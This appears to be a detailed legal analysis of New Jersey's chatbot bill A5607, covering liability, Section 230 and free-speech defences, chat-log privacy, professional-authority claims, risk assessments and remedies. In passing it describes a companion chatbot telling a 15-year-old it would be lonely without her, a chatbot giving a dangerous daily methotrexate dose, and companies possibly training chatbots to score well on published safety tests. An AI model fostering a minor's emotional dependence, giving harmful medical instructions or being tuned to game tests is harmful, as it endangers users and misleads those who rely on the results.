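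HB5044 had already stalled by then. The House sent it back to its Rules Committee on 27 March 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *HB5044*, 2026), which Warnick describes as the usual sign that a bill is finished for the session. Two Senate bills on AI product liability stayed active longer. One, SB 3590, would allow claims against developers for defective design, inadequate warnings and breach of express warranty. It would also presume a defect if a business using a high-impact system had not documented its testing and risk management, though the business could rebut this.

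New Jersey's legislators would benefit from considering SB 3590. Its list of defects would answer NetChoice's complaint about unlimited liability, and a presumption against companies that fail to test would help users who cannot examine how the chatbot works. The presumption would do little for the man in Trenton, whose developer tested carefully, but it would greatly help plaintiffs facing a careless company.

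### First Amendment defences

Even if A5607 were perfectly clear, the First Amendment would limit the liability it could impose for speech. Companies have already used the amendment against injury claims. In the Florida State University case, OpenAI raised a First Amendment defence, and the widow has told the court that the amendment does not protect the company's conduct. OpenAI also argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

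Character Technologies also raised a free speech defense in *Garcia*. Judge Conway was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that early stage. She left the question open, and the case settled before she decided it.

The Rodgers decision is more favourable to companies. In a passage that The Volokh Conspiracy highlights, the judges warned that strict liability for distributing ideas would raise "serious First Amendment concerns". New Jersey's legislature can change the state's definition of a product, but that would not remove a constitutional concern.

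In a case that closely resembles the methotrexate example, two people became seriously ill after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms to eat. In 1991 a federal appeals court in California held that the publisher was not liable, because the ideas in a book are not a product. The judges contrasted the encyclopedia with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. They suggested that software might also be a product when it fails to produce the intended result.

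A chatbot resembles the book when it discusses whether a novel is any good, and the chart when it tells a particular patient how often to take a medicine. The patient wants a correct answer, not someone's point of view. New Jersey would have its best chance of defending A5607 in cases of this second type. A claim that a chatbot's political arguments distressed a user would be much more vulnerable.

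Reading A5607 to cover any injury would also make it harder to defend. The Supreme Court has been wary of liability without fault for speech since the 1960s, when it held that public officials cannot win defamation suits over mere mistakes. A company could argue that unlimited liability for honest errors would make chatbots refuse to answer legitimate questions about health or law. Requiring plaintiffs to prove a defective design would weaken that argument, because the claim would then be about how the company built the chatbot.

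### Section 230 defences

Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. For example, a website is generally not liable for a user's defamatory comment. Section 230 also overrides inconsistent state law, so A5607 could not remove this protection.

The defence fits chatbots badly because a company loses protection for content that it helped to create or develop, and a chatbot composes its own answers. The instruction to the man in Trenton to take methotrexate every day came from the chatbot, not from any website, though a developer might argue that the chatbot merely rearranged information from its training data. The defence is stronger where a chatbot accurately quotes a web page that is wrong.

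Federal courts in New Jersey must also follow *Anderson v. TikTok*, a 2024 appeals court ruling. A ten-year-old girl had died after attempting a "blackout challenge" that TikTok's algorithm recommended to her. The judges held that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not protect the company from claims over them. By that reasoning, the answers a chatbot writes are almost certainly its company's own expression too.

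Under that reasoning, developers who describe a chatbot's answers as their own speech to gain First Amendment protection undermine their defence under Section 230. Attributing the answers to other people instead weakens their claim that the state is punishing them for speaking. A company can plead both defences in the alternative, but a judge is unlikely to accept both for the same answer.

Distributors have a stronger defense under Section 230. An app store that offers another company's chatbot does not write the chatbot's answers, so it can argue with some force that they are information from someone else. Plaintiffs would reply that they are suing over the distribution of a defective product, and courts have disagreed about when that argument defeats Section 230. A5607's coverage of distributors may therefore help injured users less than its wording suggests, at least when the distributor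 did not help design the chatbot.

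## Limits on the use of chat logs and personal data

A5607 would restrict what chatbot providers can do with chat logs and other personal data. Chat logs are often the best evidence in an injury claim over a chatbot, but they can also reveal that someone is in debt, pregnant or about to leave a spouse. Giella cites a 2025 Rutgers University study in which 57% of New Jersey residents had used ChatGPT at least once, so the restrictions would matter to much of the state.

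The official statement that Pizarro reproduces is clear about outside data, sale and retention. For advertising and some other uses, it mentions only bans "under certain circumstances". The model bill lists possible circumstances, though the sponsors may have changed the details, as they did with retention.

Several of the rules depend on affirmative consent. Under the model that Fairplay co-wrote, as posted on EPIC's website, a company must ask for this consent in a separate, prominent notice in plain language, and refusing must not take more steps than agreeing. Accepting general terms of use or continuing to use the chatbot does not count as consent. The official statement uses the term "affirmative consent" but does not define it.

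### Personal data from outside the conversation

A5607 would bar providers from shaping a chatbot's answers with personal data that the user did not enter into the chatbot. Providers could use such data only if it is necessary to fulfil the user's express request and the user has given affirmative consent.

Consent alone is therefore not enough. Suppose a company runs an email service, a search engine and a chatbot. It could not give the chatbot a user's search history just to make conversations feel more personal, even if the user consented. The chatbot could search the user's email for a flight confirmation if the user asked it to and had consented. The model's drafters want this rule to curb manipulative companion-like features. A chatbot that mentions a break-up it found on social media can seem to know the user far better than it does.

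The rule is awkward for ordinary customer service. A customer who asks a shop's chatbot about a late parcel wants the shop to look up the order, but the order record is outside data, so the shop would first need to show a consent notice. The Appropriations Committee could drop the consent condition where the user has asked for that data.

The rule would allow most chatbot memory. The model defines "input data" as information that a user provides to a chatbot and sets no time limit, so a chatbot could recall something the user said last year. But the model counts inferences as personal data, so a chatbot could remember "I split up with Tom" but might need a request and consent to use a note that the user is lonely. Many memory features store summaries written by the chatbot, and it is hard to say whether those count as input data or inferences.

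### Advertising

The model legislation prohibits using a chat log to decide whether to show a user an advertisement, to choose what to advertise, or to customise the advertisement, even if the user consents. According to its introduction, Meta has already started using chat logs to target advertisements. If A5607 kept the model's wording, Meta would have to stop doing this in New Jersey.

This ban is wider than most advertising rules because it covers the current conversation as well as past ones. A provider could not show a paid advertisement for running shoes in response to a question about running shoes. It could still show every user the same advertisement, or choose one based on the user's town.

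The model's definition of an advertisement leaves a large gap, though, because it covers only promotions that a provider displays in exchange for money or something else of value from the brand. A hotel's virtual concierge could therefore use a guest's remarks to sell a longer stay at the same hotel.

Advertising can pay for free chatbots, so a provider that lost its most valuable kind of advertising under a total ban might limit the free version or charge for it. But a consent rule would protect users poorly here, because companies would have a strong incentive to keep asking until people agreed.

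### Minors' data

The model legislation would require a parent's consent before a provider processed a child's chat log or personal data. Each state would choose whether this applies to users under 13 or under 18. Giella reports that A5607 would restrict the use of children's personal data, but does not say which ages it covers.

The choice of age matters a great deal because "processing" in the model includes any use or storage of data, so a chatbot cannot answer a question without processing it. If the limit were 18, a 17-year-old would need a parent's consent to ask a homework helper about photosynthesis or a shop's bot about a refund. A limit of 13 would add less, since the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) already requires parental consent in many such cases.

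Under the model, the duty applies if the provider knows or should know the user's age from objective circumstances. This standard is stricter than that of SB 243, which relies on actual knowledge. A provider could not easily ignore a user who mentions being in eighth grade.

### Training

The model bans training on the conversations of users under 18, even if a parent agrees. For adults, it requires affirmative consent. A5607 appears to have a consent rule too, because it would prohibit retaliation against users who refuse to let a provider train on their data.

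Several leading developers train on consumers' conversations unless the user opts out. A consent rule would reverse that default. Most people keep default settings, so developers would probably lose much of this training data from New Jersey.

A developer probably could not avoid the rule by removing names from the conversations, because the model legislation exempts de-identified information from its definition of personal data but has no such exemption for chat logs. However, its definition of training excludes safety work, so a developer that found its chatbot giving dangerous advice could use those conversations to correct it without asking the users.

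### Profiling

Under A5607, a provider could use a classification of a user's personality or behaviour only as far as necessary to fulfil the user's express request. The model applies the same limit to creating the classification.

A companion app might infer that a user is impulsive, lonely and responsive to guilt, then time its messages accordingly. The rule would forbid this because the user did not ask for it. A user who asked for a personality test could still get one, but the provider could not reuse the result to sell a subscription.

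Harmless adaptation is harder to classify. A chatbot that detects that a user prefers short answers has arguably identified a behavioural characteristic. The user can solve the problem by asking for short answers, but a provider would be safer if the attorney general's rules clarified whether such adaptation counts.

According to its highlights, the version of the model bill on Fairplay's website limits emotional profiles that companies create or use "without consent". The official statement on A5607 instead ties profiling to the user's request and does not mention consent, so a provider apparently could not rely on a user's general agreement to profiling.

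### Sale

A5607 would ban the sale of chat logs, and the official statement mentions no exception for consent. The model defines a sale as any exchange of data for money or other valuable consideration, or making data available to a third party. It excludes sharing data with a contractor that processes it for the provider, and disclosures that the user directs with affirmative consent, such as sending a conversation to a travel agent to make a booking.

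The ban covers chat logs but does not expressly cover inferences drawn from them. A provider could sell a data broker a list of users who sleep badly and argue that the list contains no chat logs. A court might well reject that argument, because the definition of a chat log includes any "record" of what a user typed. Legislators could settle the matter by also banning the sale of such inferences.

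The model also has no exception for the sale of a whole company. If a small companion app failed, its owner might have to delete users' conversations before selling the business. Many users would welcome the deletion, but buyers would pay less for the business.

### The two-year retention limit

The largest known difference between A5607 and the model is that A5607 would limit retention to two years instead of ten, unless another law required longer. The shorter limit could change what companies do. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic announced that it would keep conversations for up to five years if users let it train on them.

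A shorter retention period limits what a hacker can steal and what a company can learn about a user over time. But the official statement mentions no exception for users who want to keep their conversations. Someone who has planned a novel with a chatbot over three years would lose the first year of those conversations unless they had downloaded them.

The limit also fits poorly with A5607's liability rules. New Jersey generally gives an injured person two years to sue, and for a child the period usually starts at 18. A girl injured by a chatbot at 14 could therefore sue until she turned 20, but the provider would normally have deleted the conversations by the time she was 16. A company must preserve evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but it may not know that anyone was hurt.

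The model's ten-year period would avoid most of these problems by having companies keep far more private material on their servers. It would be better to keep the two-year limit and let users ask a provider to store a conversation for longer.

### Access, retaliation and security

A5607 would require providers to let users view and download their chat logs at any time, in a portable format. Some large chatbots already have an export function, but shops' customer service bots often don't. The right belongs to the user, and it is unclear whether parents could exercise it after a child's death.

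According to the official statement, providers must "retain" the logs in this format. Taken literally, this would force providers to store conversations they would rather delete, including those in a temporary chat mode. The statement is probably a loose summary of the model's rule, which gives access only to logs that the provider "has retained". The committee should check the wording, because requiring more storage would partly defeat the purpose of a privacy bill.

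Providers also could not discriminate or retaliate against users who refused consent for training or who accessed their logs. In the model, this covers refusing service, charging a different price and lowering quality. A company could not offer a cheaper subscription to people who let it train on their conversations. It could still charge more for a business plan with better features, but a plan that added only an exemption from training would be hard to defend. The official statement describes no similar protection for users who refuse to let a chatbot draw on outside data.

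Finally, each provider would need a data security programme with administrative, technical and physical safeguards, such as staff training, encryption and locked server rooms. The safeguards would have to be proportionate to the amount and nature of the data, so a tutoring business would not need the same ones as OpenAI. The model would also require providers to publish the programme, a requirement that the official statement on A5607 does not mention.

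### Government access to conversations

The model law would bar government bodies from demanding chat logs without a wiretap warrant. These warrants are harder to get than ordinary search warrants because police usually have to show that normal investigative methods have failed or are unlikely to work.

New Jersey's sponsors seem to have dropped this rule. The official statement does not include it, and neither Giella nor EPIC mentions it, though EPIC would have had good reason to publicize it. The omission is strong but not conclusive evidence, because the statement is only a summary.

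One possible reason is that the rule would have hampered enforcement. Under the model's wording, the attorney general might need a wiretap warrant to obtain chat logs from a provider suspected of selling them. Legislators could have exempted such investigations and kept the rule for police. Without the rule, law enforcement could seek conversations under existing law, and A5607 would protect users only by making providers delete old conversations.

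### Example: insomnia and a mattress advertisement

Suppose a 45-year-old woman in Camden tells a general-purpose chatbot that she has slept badly for months and asks what might help. The provider can use her words to answer her. It also wants to show her a mattress advertisement, remember her insomnia next month and train on the conversation. This example assumes that A5607 follows the model where the official statement is vague.

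The provider could not use a user's conversation to choose which advertisement to show her, even with her consent. If she asked which mattress to buy, the chatbot could recommend one, as long as no mattress company had paid for the recommendation.

Under A5607, if a user told a chatbot that she was sleeping badly, it could ask her a month later whether she was sleeping better. It would not need her consent, because she supplied the information herself, but the provider would have to delete the conversation after two years. If the provider classified her as anxious, it could not use that label to keep her talking late at night.

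Under A5607, a provider would have to ask for a user's permission in a separate notice before training on their conversations. If the user refused, the provider could not slow down their chatbot or raise their subscription price. It could not train on a 16-year-old's conversations at all.

### Data rules in the California and New York chatbot laws

Chatbot legislation often covers data protection. Gluck and Fryc list it as one of six core types of requirement in *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026) and track it separately from safety and disclosure in *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker*. The older companion laws, however, contain very little data protection.

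California's SB 243 does not limit the sale or retention of user data, or its use for advertising or training. Its one data rule keeps personal information out of the annual reports on crisis referrals. If the woman lived in Sacramento, SB 243 would allow everything the provider wanted to do.

The New York companion law also sets no such limits. It mentions stored information only to define an AI companion. *Senator Kristen Gonzalez’s Leading Chatbot Liabilities Legislation Included in 25-26 State Budget* (Gonzalez, 2025) presented the law as a response to the risks of using chatbots for social interaction, and the law's crisis protocol and notices match that aim.

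S9051B offers more protection, but only to minors. It limits how a chatbot can use what they confided earlier and requires operators to delete age-check data. The signed act does not stop companies from storing what minors tell a chatbot, although Bloomberg Government reported in June that platforms could not "retain minor users' data".

New York's S9051B limits chatbot memory more strictly than A5607 does. If a 16-year-old in Buffalo told a chatbot about her insomnia, it could not ask her the next month how she was sleeping. In New Jersey it apparently could, if a parent had given any consent the bill required. S9051B does not ban training on her conversations, though the model legislation would.

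### What general privacy statutes already require

General privacy statutes also apply to chatbots, so A5607 would add less to existing law than a comparison with SB 243 and the New York companion law alone suggests.

**New Jersey.** The New Jersey Data Privacy Act has been in force since 15 January 2025, according to *New Jersey*, the law firm Orrick's list of the state's AI laws. It gives residents the right to see, correct, delete and download their personal data, and to opt out of its sale, of targeted advertising and of some profiling. Companies need consent to process sensitive data, which includes health conditions, and must keep personal data reasonably secure.

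The act's definition of targeted advertising covers only advertisements based on activity across unrelated websites and apps, so it doesn't cover a chatbot provider that uses its own conversations to choose its own advertisements. A5607 would cover this use. It would also add the retention limit, a consent rule for training on conversations that contain nothing sensitive, and a right for users to sue over certain violations, which the act lacks. The change would be biggest for small companies, because the act generally applies to companies that handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers a year, or 25,000 if they profit from selling it, and the official statement on A5607 includes no such threshold.

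New Jersey also has a newer law, the Fair Price Protection Act, which from August 2027 will ban grocery prices based on personal data, as Orrick notes. For example, it would bar a supermarket from charging a customer more for steak because she had told its chatbot about a dinner party.

**California.** The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents similar rights to see, correct and delete their data, and to opt out of its sale. They can also limit the use of sensitive information. Companies may keep personal information only as long as reasonably necessary for a purpose they have disclosed. The law mostly lets companies proceed until a user objects, while A5607 would ban some practices and require permission for others. New Jersey users would have a fixed deletion date, a ban on selling chat logs and the right to be asked before their data is used to train AI, all of which Californians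 lack.

The New York Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 2025, protects users under 18 when an operator knows they are minors or directs its service mainly at minors. The operator may not sell their data. For users aged 13 to 17, it needs informed consent for any processing that is not strictly necessary, and neither advertising nor research and development counts as necessary. Training on a teenager's conversations therefore probably requires consent already. The model bans such training outright, and A5607 would also protect adults.

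The case of the woman in Camden shows how much these statutes matter. The table assumes that the provider is large enough for the general statutes to apply and, as before, that A5607 follows the model.

| Provider's plan | A5607, if enacted | New Jersey Data Privacy Act | California Consumer Privacy Act, if she lived there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a mattress advertisement from the chat | Banned | Needs consent, because insomnia is a health condition | Allowed unless she limits the use of her health information |
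| Remember her insomnia next month | Allowed, for up to two years | Needs consent | Allowed if reasonably necessary for the service |
| Train on the conversation | Needs affirmative consent | Needs consent | Generally allowed if the provider has disclosed it |
| Sell the chat log to a mattress maker | Banned | Needs consent | Allowed unless she opts out |

New Jersey already requires the provider to get a user's consent for most of what it wants to do with her sensitive data, and A5607 would turn two of those consent rules into bans. The bill would make more difference for information that the Data Privacy Act does not treat as sensitive, such as her taste in jazz. The provider can now use a remark about jazz for its own advertising without asking her, but A5607 would forbid that.

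### The surveillance objection

A5607 would limit how companies use conversations, but it could also lead them to monitor those conversations more closely. Reclaim the Net's *New Jersey Wants “Accountable” Chatbots, But At What Privacy Cost?* questions the bill's effect on privacy. Three parts of the bill give reason for concern.

The monthly assessment of risks to users may lead providers to look for those risks in real conversations. Liability without fault may also lead them to scan every chat for signs of danger. Rules for minors give providers a reason to analyse how users write or ask everyone for identification, since these are the easiest ways to find out a user's age. That incentive is especially strong if providers are responsible for what they should have known about age.

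The model's privacy rules would do little to stop such scanning. Processing chat logs for user safety does not count as profiling, and changing a model to reduce risks does not count as training. A provider could therefore label conversations by the user's apparent risk of suicide and keep the labels. These exceptions are sensible because a chatbot needs to detect that a user is suicidal before it can help. But they also allow providers to create records that an insurer, an employer or the police might want.

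On the monthly assessments, supporters can reasonably reply that nothing in the official statement requires providers to read private chats or verify ages. The statement requires them to assess "the chatbot", which they can do with invented users and test conversations. If a provider did examine chat logs for safety, A5607's ban on sale, two-year limit and security programme would still apply to those logs.

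Another New Jersey bill, A4013, would require certain platforms to monitor users' behaviour and give mental health warnings, according to CCIA (2026), which opposes the bill partly on privacy grounds. The official statement for A5607 contains no comparable explicit requirement.

The reply is weaker on liability and age. A bill can make surveillance the safest choice for a company without requiring it, and promises about later use do little to reassure someone who wanted a private conversation. EPIC, quoted by Reclaim the Net, argues for strong liability on the grounds that major chatbot companies have repeatedly failed to put user safety ahead of profits. That is a reason to regulate them, but also to worry about giving them another justification for reading chats.

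Legislators could meet much of the objection without weakening the safety rules by letting providers run the monthly assessments on test conversations and barring them from using safety labels for anything except safety. They should also restore a warrant rule for police, because closer monitoring of conversations makes companies' records more useful to the state.

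## Content and safety duties in A5607

A5607 contains few rules on how a chatbot may talk to people. It would bar providers from presenting chatbot answers as professional advice. It would also require them to assess their chatbots for risks every month, reduce those risks and publish information on their websites, but the attorney general would write most of the details. The California and New York statutes include specific safety measures, several of which A5607 appears to lack.

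### Claims of professional authority

Giella's account of A5607 includes the ban on presenting a chatbot's outputs as professional advice. The official statement does not mention the ban, but it refers to "content" requirements, which could include it. The details below come from the January 2026 version of the model bill that Fairplay co-wrote, and New Jersey's sponsors may have changed them.

The model legislation prohibits any "term, letter, or phrase" that indicates or implies that a licensed professional provided or endorsed an answer, or that the answer is equivalent to a professional's. It names healthcare professionals, lawyers, accountants and certified financial planners or fiduciaries, and leaves a blank for other occupations that the state licenses, which in New Jersey include plumbers and electricians. The word "letter" presumably covers abbreviations such as "M.D." and "CPA".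 The rule applies to advertising and the interface as well as to answers, so a provider could not call a chatbot "Dr. Rivera, psychologist" even if the chatbot never mentioned a licence.

The rule restricts claims of authority, not advice. Three sentences show the difference:

- **"As a licensed pharmacist, I'd advise one tablet a week."** Banned, because it attributes the advice to a licensed professional.
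- **"This contract is as reliable as one from a lawyer."** Banned, because it claims equivalence, although the chatbot does not pretend to be a lawyer.
- **"Patients with rheumatoid arthritis normally take methotrexate once a week."** Allowed, because it gives medical information without claiming a professional's authority.

This rule would allow the third sentence even if it were wrong. The chatbot that told the man in Trenton to take methotrexate daily would not have broken the rule, so he would have to rely on A5607's liability rules.

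Some sentences are harder to classify. "My diagnosis is gout" uses a doctor's word but does not claim a licence, and a court could decide either way. The model also has no exception for fiction. If a playwright asked a chatbot to write a surgeon's lines, a court would probably find that they did not imply a real surgeon had written them. The sponsors could easily make this explicit in the bill.

A more serious problem is that the model's rule also covers true claims, even though its list of highlights describes a ban on *falsely* representing that a chatbot can give qualified advice. In the methotrexate example, pharmacists had checked thousands of the chatbot's answers. Users might want to know that, but telling them could put the developer at risk of breaking the rule, because the pharmacists' review might count as an endorsement. A hospital whose nurses review its chatbot's answers would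 face the same risk. The First Amendment protects truthful advertising much more than misleading advertising, so the sponsors should limit the rule to false or misleading claims.

The model treats a promise of confidentiality as another claim of professional authority because people expect a doctor or lawyer to keep their secrets, while a court can order a company to hand over chat logs. But the ban would also apply to a provider that never voluntarily shared conversations and clearly explained the legal limits.

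Existing law covers some false claims. Dechert's *Artificial Advice, Real Liability* (2026) describes a January 2025 order by the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, that required the company DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and stop claiming that its AI service "operates like a human lawyer". In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws, alleging that its chatbot harmed children and deceived adults, according to Levy. A5607 would add most to existing law in cases that fall short of an outright lie, such as an interface that only hints at a doctor's approval.

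### New York's S7263

New York's legislature is considering S7263, a bill on the same problem, which its sponsors have changed substantially. The original version would have prohibited chatbots from giving any "substantive response, information, or advice" that would amount to unlicensed professional practice if a person gave it. Because it regulated the advice itself, a chatbot that drafted a contract for a particular user could have broken the rule even if it repeatedly told the user it was not a lawyer.

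Perkins Coie's *New York Bill Would Create Private Right of Action Against Chatbot Proprietors* explains that under that version, anyone harmed could have sued for actual damages. The law firm found it unclear where general information ended and professional practice began, and it expected some companies to restrict or abandon chatbots for legal and health questions. *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance* (Clark, 2026) reports that the Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,200 companies, argued that the bill would hinder chatbots in providing basic information and expose operators to frivolous lawsuits.

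Bloomberg Government's *New York’s Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) accepted that a chatbot that claims to be a lawyer and invents a bar number is a consumer protection problem, but objected that the New York bill went far beyond impersonation. A similar bill in Virginia did not get out of committee, according to Dechert.

The sponsors conceded this point when they amended the bill on 26 May 2026. The current text, S7263-A, published by the New York State Senate, prohibits an operator from *knowingly* letting a chatbot impersonate a licensed practitioner in a way that would be illegal for a person. It no longer restricts substantive advice, so earlier descriptions of S7263 as a ban on legal or medical advice are out of date.

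The amendment also removed users' right to sue, though the title of S7263-A still refers to "liability for damages". Only the attorney general could enforce the amended bill, with civil penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In March, the bill's Senate sponsor had argued that people should be able to seek damages over chatbots that claim to be doctors or lawyers (Gonzalez, 2026, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez on her bill to address AI Chatbots*).

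Because S7263-A uses the word "knowingly", the state would probably have to prove that an operator knew about the impersonation, even though the bill presumes that operators know a chatbot cannot lawfully practise a profession. That would be easy if a company sold a chatbot as a licensed therapist, and hard if a general-purpose chatbot invented a medical licence once. Operators would also escape liability if a user intentionally got around their safeguards. An earlier Assembly version, A6545-B, included neither limit, but the New York State Assembly's *A06545 Summary* lists the latest version, A6545-C, as the same as the Senate's.

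Of the three sample sentences, only the pharmacist's would break S7263-A. The contract sentence claims to match a lawyer's work but doesn't impersonate anyone. S7263-A also leaves out accountants and financial planners, and it doesn't cover developers that only license their technology to an operator. If A5607 follows the model, it would be stricter than New York's bill on claims of authority. Neither bill would stop a chatbot from giving medical or legal information.

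LegiScan's *NY S07263* shows that the Senate sent the bill to its Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, and New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025) still lists it there. The Assembly bill reached third reading, the stage before a floor vote, on 1 June. Unless both chambers pass the bill before New York's two-year legislative session ends this month, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in 2027.

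### Monthly risk assessments

A5607 would require a provider to assess its chatbot every month for risks of harm to users and to mitigate those risks under rules from the attorney general, according to the official statement that Pizarro reproduces. The statement does not define harm or describe an acceptable level of risk.

The January model leaves almost all of this to the attorney general, who would have to decide:

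- which risks of harm providers must look for;
- how they must measure those risks;
- what they must do to reduce them;
- what information they must publish.

If the attorney general told providers of general-purpose chatbots to ask 1,000 test questions about medicines each month and count the wrong answers, a provider might find 20 errors. These would hardly matter if they were all about the colour of a tablet, but a single instruction to take methotrexate daily could kill someone. The rules would have to account for the severity of errors and specify when a provider must correct them, restrict the chatbot or withdraw it. Lenient rules could make the assessment a formality, while very strict rules could make it impossible to offer a general-purpose chatbot.

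The rules could take a long time, because the model sets no deadline for them and a state agency normally has to publish a proposal and consider public comments first. California's age-check regulations, for example, were still a proposal two years after the law that called for them. Until New Jersey had rules, a provider would know that it had to assess its chatbot but not what to measure, and the duty to mitigate risks would require little in practice.

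There are good reasons to leave technical details out of a statute. Ross Barnes, the AI consultant, told Giella that rules should address how companies deploy and supervise chatbots and should not be tied to today's technology, "because the capability moves every quarter". An attorney general can update a list of tests more easily than a legislature can amend a law. But the legislature could name the most serious harms and set a deadline for the first rules.

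A5607's monthly schedule is much more demanding than California's. SB 1119 requires an assessment before an operator releases or substantially modifies a chatbot that children can use, while A5607 would require one every month, whatever the users' ages. Frequent tests are sensible for a chatbot like ChatGPT, because developers often update such products and a small change can affect answers in unexpected ways. Monthly tests are excessive for a shop's returns bot that has not changed for months.

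This approach would also make several companies responsible for the same chatbot. A tutoring business and the developer of its AI model might both have to test the homework helper, although the tutoring business may lack the staff. An app store could argue that the chatbots it distributes are not "its" chatbots, but if that argument failed, it would have to assess thousands of them. The attorney general could avoid much of this duplication by letting a business rely on its supplier's tests and check only its own changes.

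The assessments could also become evidence in injury claims. If a provider recorded in March that its chatbot gave dangerous dosing advice and had not fixed the fault by June, a patient injured in June would have a strong case. This gives companies a reason to fix faults quickly, but also to describe them vaguely. Detailed measurement rules would make vague reporting harder.

### What providers would have to publish

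According to the official statement, A5607 requires providers to put "certain information" about their chatbots on their websites. Under the January model, providers update this information monthly and the attorney general chooses the categories. The model's highlights describe the information as key user safety metrics, which suggests that providers would publish test results as well as general policies.

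This could be A5607's most useful safety rule for ordinary users. The annual reports and audit summaries that California requires will give users little basis for comparing chatbots. If every provider in New Jersey ran the same tests, a parent could compare two chatbots before letting a child use either.

Companies might train their chatbots to do well on the published tests, which would make the results a poor guide to other conversations. The attorney general could reduce this problem by changing the questions regularly and keeping some of them secret. If the rules required only a description of each provider's safety programme, the information would be of little use to anyone choosing a chatbot.

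### The two versions of the model bill

Fairplay published a revised version of its model bill in June 2026, four months before A5607's introduction, but A5607 mostly follows the January version. Both A5607 and the January version require monthly assessments for "risks of harm to users" and limit the profiling of personality and behaviour. The June version instead names specific harms, limits emotional profiling and requires providers to publish information at least quarterly. A5607 lets providers keep chat logs for up to two years, while the January version allows ten years and the June version five.

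The June version's main addition is a set of design duties. It requires providers to assess three types of risk:

- **Covered harm:** death, a suicide attempt, or a psychiatric emergency that leads to urgent medical treatment.
- **Compulsive usage:** persistent and repetitive use that significantly affects a major activity, such as sleeping, learning or socialising.
- **Emotional dependence:** a pattern in which a user relies on the chatbot as a primary source of emotional support or social connection. Signs include distress at the prospect of losing access to it.

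A provider that knows or should know that a user is under 18 must disable any feature that creates an unreasonable risk of these outcomes for that user. For example, the companion in Albany told a 15-year-old that it would be lonely without her. Under the June version, the provider would have to disable that behaviour if it created an unreasonable risk of dependence or compulsive use. The official statement on A5607 contains no such duty, although the attorney general might be able to create one through the rules on risk.

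For adults, however, the June version is weaker. It requires providers to assess the risks and publish information about them, but drops the January version's general duty to mitigate them. Its list of harms is also narrower. For example, it does not cover a wrong dose of methotrexate that damages a patient's bone marrow without killing him, while the January version lets the attorney general include such a harm. New Jersey would do best to keep the January wording for all users and add the June version's rule for minors.

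### Duties that A5607 appears to lack

Both versions of the model legislation require providers to tell users that they are talking to a chatbot. The notice must appear before the first answer, every hour after that, and whenever a user asks whether the chatbot is a real person. The official statement on A5607 lists no such notice.

That omission is not conclusive, because the statement also leaves out the ban on professional claims, which the model puts in the same section as the notice. But Giella reports the ban without mentioning a notice, and EPIC emphasises the bill's privacy and liability rules, so A5607 probably has no notice requirement. The Appropriations Committee should clarify this, since a notice every hour would be more frequent than New York's every three hours and would reach users of general-purpose chatbots.

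According to an online list of New Jersey's AI laws, the state has had a Bot Disclosure Act in force since July 2020. It covers bots that deceive people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. It would do little for someone who gradually comes to believe that a companion chatbot is human. Sweeney's separate bill, A4732, would require notices from companion operators, but not from providers of general-purpose chatbots used for something other than companionship.

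The evidence is clearer that A5607 does not require crisis protocols, break reminders or limits on sexual content for minors. The official statement and the safety sections of the two model bills list none of them. The table compares A5607 with the California and New York laws, which mostly apply to companion chatbots.

| Duty | A5607, according to the official statement | California | New York |
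|---|---|---|---|
| Tell users they are talking to a machine | None listed | Yes, if a reasonable person could be misled; periodic reminders for children from July 2027 | Yes, at the start and every three hours |
| Maintain a crisis protocol | None listed | Yes | Yes |
| Remind minors to take breaks | None listed | Yes, until the end of 2026; default time limits from July 2027 | No |
| Limit sexual content for minors | None listed | Yes, with a gap from January to June 2027 | Yes, from January 2027 |
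| Limit romantic or emotional manipulation of minors | None listed | Yes, from July 2027 | Yes, from January 2027 |

The first two gaps affect adults as well as children. If a 30-year-old in Newark told a companion app that he wanted to die, A5607 would not expressly require the app to refer him to a crisis line. New York's companion law would require a referral if he lived in Manhattan.

A5607's supporters could reply that liability makes a specific list less necessary. A provider that might have to pay damages for a user's death has a strong reason to refer suicidal users to help, even if no statute requires it. Large companies will also need crisis protocols for California and New York, and would gain little by switching them off in New Jersey.

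This argument is weaker for small companies. A company with little money and no insurance may not worry much about a lawsuit, because it couldn't pay the damages anyway. Liability also requires proof that the chatbot caused the injury, which is often difficult after a suicide, while anyone can test whether a chatbot refers a user to a crisis line. The attorney general could perhaps require crisis protocols to mitigate risk, but a company might challenge such a rule if the legislature gave no sign of wanting one.

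Other New Jersey bills, such as S4474 on companion chatbot operators, could fill some of the gaps. Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* describes a New York proposal, S5668, that would combine liability rules for all chatbots with age verification and parental consent for children who use companion chatbots in a single bill.

The same organisation warns that keeping minors away from chatbots could unjustly restrict their free expression, which is a reasonable argument for caution about age-based rules. But a provider doesn't need to know users' ages to refer suicidal users to a hotline or to tell people that a chatbot is not human. Legislators could add both duties to A5607 without requiring age checks.

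## Penalties, damages and who can sue

Under A5607, the state could seek a penalty for any breach of the bill, but users could sue over only some breaches. The claims a provider faced, and who could bring them, would depend on whether it had missed a monthly risk assessment, sold a chat log or injured a user.

### Four remedies in A5607

The official statement that Pizarro reproduces lists three remedies for breaking the bill's rules. A claim for an injury is a fourth.

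- Civil penalty: the provider pays the state $5,000 for each violation.
- Injunction: the attorney general can ask a court to order the provider to stop.
- User's suit: a user harmed by a violation of "certain provisions" can sue in the Superior Court for actual damages or $5,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus reasonable attorney fees and court costs.
- Injury claim: a user injured by the chatbot can claim compensation under the bill's liability rules, with no fixed sum.

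Suppose the provider in the mattress example sold the Camden woman's chat log. It would owe the state $5,000, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop further sales. The woman could sue for $5,000 even if she had lost no money. If her employer saw the log and fired her, and this cost her $30,000 in wages, she could claim that amount instead. She would probably have no injury claim, because the chatbot's answers didn't cause the harm.

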